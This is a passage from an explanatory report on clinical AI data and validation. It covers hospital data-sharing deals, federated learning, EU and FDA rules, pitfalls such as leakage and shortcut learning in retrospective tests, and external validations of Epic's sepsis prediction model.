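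Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York made a deal of this kind with Paige, the company behind the prostate software described earlier. People from inside the hospital had founded Paige, and by 2018 the hospital had given it exclusive rights to use an archive of about 25 million tissue slides and had taken a stake in the company. Some of the hospital's pathologists objected that a few colleagues stood to profit from patients' tissue and from diagnoses the whole department had made over decades.

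In August 2025 Tempus bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in shares. The purchase gave Tempus almost 7 million digitized slides and associated clinical data, licensed from Memorial Sloan Kettering. A hospital that chooses one partner may therefore end up dealing with another. It can reduce this risk by limiting exclusivity to a particular product and a few years, requiring its consent before the license is transferred, and keeping the right to let independent researchers test models on the data.

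Some hospital systems now run their own data businesses. UPMC, in Pittsburgh, has a commercial arm that promotes its patient data through a service called Ahavi. UPMC Enterprises' *Health Care Innovation in 2026* (2026) describes data from routine care as a core ingredient of clinical AI. It also discloses that UPMC has a financial interest in Abridge, which makes the note-writing tool that UPMC's doctors use. Because such an organization supplies data, invests in products and buys them, its reasons for refusing an outside researcher's request may be hard to judge.

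In the best-known British dispute, the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed in 2015 to give DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The trust argued that it was sharing the records for patients' direct care, for which British clinicians can usually assume consent. But it had sent the records while the app was still in testing, and most of the patients would never need an alert.

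In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected this use of their records, and the trust had not told them enough about it. The regulator required changes but imposed no fine. A later damages claim on behalf of the patients failed in court. Although Streams relied on a standard National Health Service formula and the case was not about training AI on patient records, it is relevant to AI projects because a useful medical purpose did not justify transferring so many records without properly informing patients.

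Sharing de-identified records can still lead to lawsuits. The University of Chicago gave Google patient records without names but with dates and free-text notes, and a former patient sued in 2019. He argued that Google could identify the patients by combining the dates with location data from phones. The courts dismissed the case without finding that Google had done so.

Hospitals have reasons for caution even when no money is involved. AAMC's *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a submission to the US government from the association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, warns that hospitals struggle to guarantee adequate de-identification as more sophisticated models make re-identification easier. Hospitals also lose control of data once it leaves their systems, and the companies that receive it may not have the same duties to patients. The AAMC's members benefit from keeping control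 of valuable data, but the risk it describes is real because a hospital cannot recall a data set after a leak.

Companies also have a reasonable case for keeping their labeled images secret, because publishing them all would let competitors copy years of work. That doesn't justify withholding a description of the patients, including their ages, diagnoses and hospitals, and the machines that scanned them. Buyers need this information to judge whether a model is likely to suit their own patients, and competitors couldn't train a model with it.

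### How limited access affects research

Because so few intensive care data sets are open, many papers use the same ones. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, found 1,307 clinical papers based on the main open databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston collection, and 1,186 used only one database. Two-thirds of the studies examined death, which is easy to find in a record.

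Kallout and colleagues searched only for papers that used open databases, so their count doesn't show how much intensive care research depends on them. Smaller reviews give some idea of this. In *Machine Learning Models in Sepsis Outcome Prediction for ICU Patients*, 11 of 19 studies used MIMIC or eICU, a similar database covering many US hospitals. The share was about 32% in *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models*, a review of models that follow blood tests over time. A model trained on one hospital's records may learn both the signs of disease and that hospital's practices, such as when its doctors order a test.

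The collections have also made a great deal of research possible. MIT HST reports that more than 15,000 publications cited PhysioNet in one year and that PhysioNet's registered users come from over 180 countries. When two groups disagree about a result from MIMIC, others can rerun the analysis, which they can't do with a private archive. Since 2022, Johnson and colleagues have withheld the data of 15,748 patients from public release as a test set, so models can be tested on Boston patients whose data their developers have never seen.

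The problem extends beyond intensive care. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* examined 171 studies and found only seven that drew patients from more than one country. Of the studies that reported a location, none came from a low-income country. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* cites an earlier estimate that 70–90% of the US patient groups used to train clinical models come from New York, California and Massachusetts. These states have many large research hospitals, so the pattern probably reflects who can obtain data more than where models are needed.

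Medical image sets are also small by the standards of general AI. Stanford HAI puts the difference at roughly 100 times, but its own examples imply larger gaps:

| Type of model | Medical example | General example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | MAIRA-2: 1.4 million chest X-rays | DINOv3: 1.7 billion images | About 1,200 times |
| Images and text | RadFM: 16 million scans with text | OpenCLIP: 5.85 billion image–text pairs | About 370 times |

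The sizes of medical and general photo datasets are only roughly comparable, since one CT scan can contain hundreds of image slices and a chest X-ray model doesn't need everyday photographs. A smaller dataset may be enough for a narrow task. Scarcity matters most for rare diseases, where even a large hospital may have only a few dozen cases.

When a company owns both the data and the model, outsiders can often see little more than the model's output. The AAMC complains that hospitals don't always have enough information to understand how a tool works, even though they may be liable for its mistakes. Hospitals usually can't retrain the tool either. Ong and colleagues could correct the eye model described earlier because they had the model and could label new scans, but a hospital with a commercial product typically has to report the fault and wait for the company to fix it.

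### Secure environments, federated learning and synthetic data

One remedy is a secure research environment, where researchers log in to a system that holds the records, analyze them there and take out only results that staff or software have checked. N3C and All of Us work this way. The setup greatly reduces the risk that someone will copy the records, and a hospital can stop access at any time. But researchers still need approval, may have to pay for computing and may be unable to add their own data.

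Exporting a trained model is harder than exporting a table of results, because a model can memorize parts of its training data. Johnson and colleagues tell researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. A team that plans to install its model in hospitals should therefore ask before training starts whether it can export the model.

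Federated learning leaves the records in each hospital and moves the model instead. It usually works as follows:

1. The hospitals agree on the task, the definitions and the design of the model, and each prepares its own data.
2. A central computer sends every hospital the same starting model.
3. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients for a short time.
4. Each hospital returns the changed parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. It doesn't send any patient records.
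5. The central computer averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends out the new version.
6. The hospitals repeat the cycle until the model stops improving.

Suppose one hospital has 9,000 patients and another has 1,000. If training sets a parameter to 0.2 at the first and 0.7 at the second, the average weighted by patient count is 0.25. This is much closer to the larger hospital's value, so the shared model may still fit the smaller hospital poorly.

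In 2021 Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 20 institutions had used federated learning to train a model to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. Its average AUROC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. This shows the benefit of learning from more hospitals, but not that federated learning is as good as combining the records in one place.

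Federated learning also still requires much of the work described above. Every hospital needs approvals, matching definitions and labels, and no one can look at all the cases together if the model behaves strangely. Someone with access to the returned parameters can sometimes infer details about the patients whose data was used. Adding random noise or encrypting the exchange reduces this risk, but noise can make the model less accurate and encryption adds complexity. Kukhareva and colleagues consider federated learning promising for adapting models to local differences, but still at an early stage.

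Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. They are useful for teaching and for writing software while a team waits for approval. They are less useful for rare conditions, because the program has few real cases to learn from, and a program that follows its examples too closely may reproduce an actual patient's record. Synthetic records also inherit gaps in the original data. A team still needs data from real patients to show that its model works.

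### New rules in Europe and the United States

The European Health Data Space is meant to replace separate negotiations with a common legal process. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, researchers and companies will apply to a health data access body for a permit. They will work in secure environments from which they can't download personal data, and will receive records with coded identities only if anonymous data are not enough. The law forbids using the data for marketing or for decisions that harm individuals. People will be able to opt out, though governments may still allow some uses of their data for important public interests.

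The regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of this process does not exist yet. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. The provisions on research and other secondary uses will apply to most kinds of data, including EHRs, from March 2029, and to the rest, such as genomic data, from March 2031. A European team starting a project now still has to use the existing routes. Countries outside the EU will be able to apply to join the network for secondary use from March 2035.

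Companies will be able to request data under the new system, but they may also have to share it. Sidley's *Navigating the European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), a law firm's guide for life sciences companies, lists protecting intellectual property and handling opt-outs among these companies' challenges. If people with stigmatized conditions opt out more often than others, models will learn less about them. Permits won't remove the need to clean and label the records.

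The US FDA has changed its guidance on what a company must submit when its evidence comes from someone else's database. In December 2025, it announced that it would accept evidence from routine care in some device applications without always requiring identifiable data on individual patients. It said its previous approach had made most large databases impractical to use. Even so, more than 250 device authorizations since 2016 had included such evidence.

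The guidance is more cautious than the announcement, which described the change as eliminating a "major barrier". FDA still recommends that companies try to obtain data on each participant when those data are accessible. A company that can't get the data may still submit its evidence, but should explain how their absence affects the results and who has access to them. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't oblige any hospital or data company to share records.

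The change will probably help developers of clinical AI models most with gathering evidence about what happens after a product is in use, such as complication rates from a registry that releases only totals. It helps much less with training a model or measuring its accuracy. To calculate sensitivity, a company has to run the model on each patient's scan or record and compare the output with that patient's diagnosis, so somebody still needs access to individual cases.

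## Testing a model on stored records and images

Once a team has its data, it usually tests the model on patients whose outcomes are already known. Researchers call this a retrospective test, and most papers on clinical AI models report no other kind. It is quick and cheap, and it can't harm anyone because the care is already over. But there are many ways to get a score that the model won't match on new patients, and most of them can happen by accident.

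### Setting up the test

A hospital with records of operations from 2018 to 2024 might build a model that estimates, at the end of an operation, the patient's risk of pneumonia in the following week. A sensible plan is to train the model on operations up to the end of 2022, use those from 2023 to adjust it and choose the alert threshold, and keep those from 2024 for a single final test. This split imitates clinical use, where the model is always applied to patients treated after those in its training data. A random split would put old and new equipment and treatments into both the training and test sets, so the test couldn't show whether the model stays accurate when they change.

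Some patients will have had operations in both 2021 and 2024. If they are in both the training and test sets, the model can score well by recognizing them. The team should remove their earlier operations from the training set but keep their later ones in the test set, because patients who return are often sicker than average and the hospital will want predictions for them too.

Setting data aside is wasteful when there isn't much of it. Collins and colleagues recommend cross-validation or bootstrapping for internal validation. In cross-validation, the team divides the patients into, say, ten groups, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been the test group. In bootstrapping, it draws many random samples from the same patients, with repeats allowed, and builds a model on each. It measures how much worse each model does on the full set than on its own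 sample, and subtracts the average drop from the original score. A team with data from several hospitals can also leave out one hospital at a time to see how much performance varies between them.

The team also has to define pneumonia. A billing code is easy to get but may be wrong, while a definition that combines symptoms, blood tests and an X-ray takes more work. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* reviews models that predict lung problems around surgery. It graded how carefully researchers had established who had the complication, and only 39 of 63 entries got the top grade. Some teams combined several complications into one label to get more cases. Most of the cases under that label are then mild, common problems such as small areas of collapsed lung, so the model learns little about rare, dangerous ones such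 as a clot in the lung.

The number of patients with the condition usually matters more than the total sample size. If 4% of patients get pneumonia, a test on 1,000 patients includes 40 cases. A model that catches 32 of them has a sensitivity of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%. With 10,000 patients and 400 cases, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. Collins and colleagues point to software that calculates minimum sample sizes for regression models. Neural networks and other flexible methods typically need more data, and many have no established sample size formula. A team can instead train on increasingly large portions of its data and see whether the score is still rising.

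The team also needs a plan for missing data. Hospitals record lung function tests inconsistently, and doctors are more likely to order one if a patient's breathing worries them, so dropping everyone without a result would leave an unrepresentative group of patients. Collins and colleagues advise against this in general and suggest methods such as estimating the missing values from the other data. The team should base those estimates on the training data alone. It also needs to decide what the model will do on the ward when a result is missing, and test it under the same conditions.

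Alongside the AUROC, the team should publish a calibration plot of predicted risks against actual event rates. Reporting results separately by age, sex, ethnicity and type of surgery can reveal a group for whom the model works badly, although 40 cases are too few to divide this way. Xu and colleagues found explicit analyses of subgroups or equity in only 20 of 275 records.

### How the share of sick patients changes the result

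Researchers often test a model on roughly equal numbers of people with and without a disease, because this gives them enough cases without thousands of healthy patients. But it inflates the positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

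Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If half of 1,000 patients are ill, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and wrongly flags 50 of the other 500, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is 90%. If only 2% are ill, the same model correctly flags 18 of 20 and wrongly flags 98 of 980. Its positive predictive value is then 18 out of 116, or about 15.5%, so a doctor who expected 90% of alerts to be right would find that most are wrong.

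In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set a chest X-ray model to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, 49% of the model's flags were right. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where only 1.2% of the X-rays had that label, 1.5% of the flags were right. Almost all of this difference came from prevalence. Specificity was also lower at the NIH (23% compared with 45%), but even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 2% of the NIH flags would have been right.

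An artificial balance in the training data also distorts the predicted risks. Some teams create one deliberately, by copying or inventing records of sick patients or leaving out healthy ones, because they believe the model needs it. Collins and colleagues advise against this. Suppose a model trained on a sample in which half the patients are sick gives a patient an 80% risk, or odds of 4 to 1. On a ward where 2% are sick, the odds before anyone examines the patient are 1 to 49, compared with 1 to 1 in the training sample. The corrected odds are therefore 4 to 49, a risk of about 7.5%. This correction works only if the training sample and the ward differ in prevalence alone.

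### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model is helped in testing by information it won't have in use. This can happen when the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, or when a team fills in missing values with averages calculated from all patients, including those in the test set. A team can also leak information by checking the final test set after each adjustment and keeping the version that scores best.

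In hospital records, leakage often comes from information entered after the time when the model is supposed to make its prediction. A model meant to predict pneumonia at the end of an operation might use an antibiotic order that a doctor wrote after suspecting pneumonia, or a diagnosis code that staff entered after the patient went home. The model then does very well on old records, which already contain these entries, and much worse at the end of a new operation, when they don't exist yet. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend checking whether generative models base their forecasts on administrative clues such as discharge codes instead of medical conditions.

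A near-perfect score is a common warning sign. The review of lung complications excluded AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.982 from its summary ranges as signs of overfitting. To look for leakage, a team can list when each input entered the record, remove any entered after the moment of prediction, and test again. It can also remove the most influential input. If the score then drops sharply, someone who knows the hospital's routines should explain why that input was so useful.

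### Shortcuts: recognizing the hospital

A shortcut is a pattern that accompanies a disease in the data but isn't part of the disease. In the classic demonstration, Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, Indiana University's network and the NIH (the public ChestX-ray14 collection). They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, keeping each patient in only one set, and held back all the Indiana images for testing.

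| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on NIH and Mount Sinai combined | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Most of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while most of those without it came from the NIH. A model can therefore rank the patients correctly in nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares just by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a trivial model that ranked patients by hospital alone and had an AUROC of 0.861.

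A version of the neural network trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To show that differences in prevalence were encouraging the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of the patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals combined and 0.732 in Indiana. When they raised the rate to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and cut it to 0.1% at the NIH, the combined score rose to 0.899 but the Indiana score fell to 0.641. A team that looked only at its own test set would therefore have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

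The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are uncertain. The 0.815, for example, could plausibly be from 0.745 to 0.885. The models trained on a single hospital were not clearly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital, and the model trained on both had the highest Indiana score. The study shows that a score from the combined hospitals can greatly overstate how well a model will do at another one, but it doesn't show that combining hospitals' data is harmful.

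A model trained on one hospital's data can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could predict pneumonia partly from where the X-ray was taken. Other shortcuts exist at almost every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who matter most, those not yet treated.

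Teams can look for shortcuts by scoring the model separately on images from each hospital and scanner, training a model to identify the source of an image, or covering the relevant organ to see whether the model still reports the disease. Testing at another hospital helps, but *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a shortcut may work there too, so a good external score doesn't prove that the model has learned to recognize the disease.

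### COVID-19 models: easy comparisons and poor labels

Researchers rushed to build imaging models during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of their tests were badly flawed. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 on models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 319 relevant papers and set aside 258 because their methods were too poorly documented. They examined the other 61 in detail (the 2021 journal version counts 62) and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They rated 54 of the papers at high risk of bias in at least one area and the rest as unclear.

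The comparison groups were often too easy to distinguish from the COVID-19 patients. Sixteen papers compared COVID-19 patients with a public set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. A table of patients' ages would reveal this problem, but 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers didn't report the demographics of their training and test groups. The sick and healthy images also tended to come from different sources. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could detect COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

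Public collections also caused leakage. Some combined older collections under a new name, and Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". A team could train on one collection and test on another without realizing that the two shared images. One paper described a test as external validation, although the test collection contained both of the paper's training sets. CT scans carry a similar risk because each one consists of many slices. If a team treats the slices as separate images and splits them at random, slices of the same patient's lungs will be in both the training and test sets.

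Labels were another weak point. Some teams decided who had the disease by looking at the same images they gave the model, so the score measured agreement with somebody's reading of the image, which may be wrong. Others labelled patients using RT-PCR, the standard laboratory test, and then compared their model with it. A model can't outperform the test that defines the right answer, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

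Several models that predicted the course of the disease did so by forecasting admission to intensive care or the use of a ventilator, which depend on doctors' decisions as well as on how sick the patient is. If intensive care was full when the data were collected, many very sick patients stayed on ordinary wards, and the model may learn that patients like them don't need intensive care. Sepsis models have a similar problem because their labels can depend on when doctors started treatment. A team can check for this by testing the model against something clinicians don't decide, such as a measured oxygen level. If it predicts admissions well but low oxygen badly, it has probably learned local practice.

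Conditions in 2020 were unusual, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria were strict. For instance, they counted fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as a high risk for sample size, although this may not be a good guide to whether a neural network will overfit. But a comparison between sick adults and small children is flawed whatever threshold is used. The case is also useful because the mistakes were ordinary, and tracing where the images came from would have revealed most of them.

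### Dataset shift and the argument about context

Even if a team avoids all of these mistakes, its model can do worse elsewhere because of dataset shift, such as older patients or different scanners. Calibration can become much worse even when the model still ranks patients well by risk. When Zech and colleagues tested models across hospitals, the slope of the calibration plot, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. Actual pneumonia rates barely rose with predicted risk at the lowest slope and rose far more steeply than predicted at the highest.

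When a model performs worse on images from another hospital, the cause can be hard to identify. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* describes experiments with four neural networks on a public collection from Guangzhou, repeated on images from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, and the score for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. Both the patients and the labeling methods differed, as the Hainan hospital also used tests for the germ responsible. Relabeling a sample of the Guangzhou cases by the Hainan method would help separate the two explanations.

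In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis, Zitnik and colleagues (2025) describe "contextual errors", where a model's answer looks reasonable given the medical record but is wrong because the model lacks or misreads something about the patient or setting. They attribute these errors to dataset shift and to training on narrow tasks, exam-style questions or general medical literature. Retraining a model for every specialty, region and patient group would take more labeled data than anyone has. They instead want models that adapt without retraining, for example by relying more on blood tests and notes when no scan is available, and tests that measure how well models do this across many settings.

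The paper's account of the problem fits the evidence, but the paper is a perspective and doesn't test the model it proposes. The pneumonia study shows why using context is difficult. A model that raises its estimates at Mount Sinai is using context correctly, because pneumonia was more common in those images. But the same adjustment inflated the combined score and didn't help in Indiana, where the model had never learned the prevalence. A sensible adjustment and a shortcut can look the same on data from familiar hospitals, so a model that adapts to its surroundings would need testing in more places than an ordinary one.

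### Current practice and reporting standards

Most teams still don't test their models at another institution. In the review of lung complications, which covers research from 2018 onward, only 9 of 59 publications (15.3%) reported doing so. Seven of the ten models for combined lung complications had an AUROC above 0.8, but only one of the ten had been tested elsewhere. Two others were tested on later patients from their own institutions and did substantially worse. De Nigris González and Mello (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, found a similar pattern across 21 reviews, with strong technical results in imaging but limited external validation.

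The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, whether the model uses traditional regression or machine learning. The checklist replaces a 2015 version and covers, among other things, where the data came from, how the team handled missing values and how well the model performed. Collins and colleagues avoid the term "validated model" because a test shows only how a model did on particular patients.

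A paper can report everything on the checklist and still describe a bad study. Reviewers can judge the study itself with the tool from *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 34 questions, 16 about how the team built the model and 18 about how they tested it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. The questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Answering "no" or "probably no" to a question about testing points to a high risk of bias. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, another review that applied the tool, lists leakage and the availability of inputs at the time of use among its checks.

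Researchers apply these standards unevenly. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous pregnancy complication, used the older version of PROBAST. Many of the studies it covered predated the new version and didn't report calibration, thresholds or safeguards against leakage, so the new version would mostly have measured missing information. Neither the lung review nor the orthopedic one formally assessed the individual studies for bias. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* introduced a system for scoring how closely papers follow TRIPOD+AI only in December 2025, so it is too early to say how much the checklist has improved reporting.

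Checklists also work only if researchers answer honestly and journals check the answers. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes papers built on data of unknown origin. In one, the researchers acknowledged the problem but still made clinical recommendations. Springer Nature journals published eleven of the papers, and one of those journals has retracted three. Collins and colleagues want researchers to document the history of their data and to publish a plan before they start, so that readers can compare the plan with the reported results. Registering these studies is still voluntary.

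## Testing a model at other hospitals: the case of sepsis prediction

Researchers often discover shortcuts and dataset shift only when they test a model on another hospital's patients. They have repeatedly tested the sepsis model that Epic supplies with its record system in this way. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Published AUROCs for its two versions range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Differences between hospitals explain part of that range, but much of it comes from how researchers define sepsis and which predictions they count.

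### When sepsis begins

Sepsis damages organs, and early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, so a few hours' warning could be valuable. But no single test shows when sepsis starts. Karandeep Singh, who helped test the Epic model in Michigan, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors often can't be certain a patient has sepsis until afterward.

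Researchers therefore use rules that a computer can apply to patient records. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score of organ failure. The computer infers the suspicion from orders for antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for germs in blood or another body fluid. Medicare's quality measure, SEP-1, looks for signs of inflammation together with organ failure. The Adult Sepsis Event definition, which US health authorities use to track sepsis, requires a longer course of antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same predictions from the second version of Epic's model:

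| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis may still date its onset differently. Suppose a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics for a patient with a fever at 11:00, the model raises an alert at 12:00, and a blood test at 14:00 shows that the kidneys are failing. The alert was an hour late if sepsis began with the doctor's orders, but two hours early if it began with the kidney result. Dutta and colleagues dated onset from the first culture or antibiotics, while some other teams using Sepsis-3 date it from the rise in the organ score.

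Sepsis-3 also counts only patients who were treated for a suspected infection. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis the staff never recognize, the alert counts as a false alarm, even though a hospital would want an alert for that patient.

### The first Epic model in Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, Healthcare Innovation reports. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at its own medical center and found an AUROC of 0.63. Michigan had supplied none of the development data, so this was an external validation of the model as well as a local validation for the hospital.

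Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6 out of 100, the model detected 843 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations in total, so only about one flag in eight was correct. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it detected had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have brought faster treatment to at most 7% of all patients with sepsis.

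The two sets of figures differ largely because Epic and Michigan measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

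Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News. That is true, but the model would then miss more cases than the 1,709 it already missed, and its AUROC would stay the same.

A later study compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the study set out to find why results varied so much between hospitals. The findings suggested that the complexity of a hospital's patients and its underlying rate of sepsis both affect how well the model works, so another hospital couldn't use even a careful result from Michigan to predict how the model would perform there.

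### How counting changes the result

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The first version of the model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. The team counted its successes in two ways:

| Which alerts count as correct | Correct alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
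|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis at any time during the visit | 2,253 | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| Sepsis within six hours after the alert | 550 | 14.7% | 7.6% |

The first row's positive predictive value of nearly a third could mislead a hospital about how useful the alerts were, because it includes late ones. In half of the 2,253 cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning was zero minutes. If late alerts don't count, the positive predictive value over the whole visit falls to about 16%.

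The six-hour sensitivity is also debatable. Ostermayer and colleagues classed 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis as "not sepsis" because the timing didn't fit the window. If these patients count as missed cases, sensitivity is about 10%. The paper also gives two different counts of alerts in the six hours before sepsis, 550 in its table and 1,126 in its text. Because staff could see the alerts, some alerts may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

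*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the first version could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and assumed that doctors suspected sepsis once they first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

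| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts it as a success when the model recognized sepsis in patients who already had it. The third row suggests that doctors learned almost nothing from the model that they hadn't already suspected. One likely reason is that the model's first version used antibiotics as an input. This is a form of leakage, because the model's score could rise as a result of a doctor having already started treatment.

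Leakage doesn't explain the whole decline, because predictions made earlier in a stay are also based on less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The third row is also a strict test, because a doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution while still undecided, and an alert could still help at that point.

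*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial model other than Epic's in two children's emergency departments. That model also performed below its vendor's figures once the researchers accounted for the alert threshold and the timing of alerts.

### Epic's reply and the second version

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pooled 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. This was below the range Epic had reported, as were the averages for Epic's readmission and end-of-life care models. Such averages obscure differences between the studies, which used different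 patients and methods.

Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. It said hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems in a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*. The point about generations is fair, because the review's search ended in August 2025. But by Epic's own count, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version that month, compared with 95 on the second, so the older results still applied to software that many hospitals were running.

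The four-system paper is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It is easy to confuse with the study by Dutta and colleagues, which appeared in the same journal less than six weeks later but covers only one health system, Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters after each system had retrained the second version on its own past patients and switched it on. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

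| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value, whole stay | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 20% |

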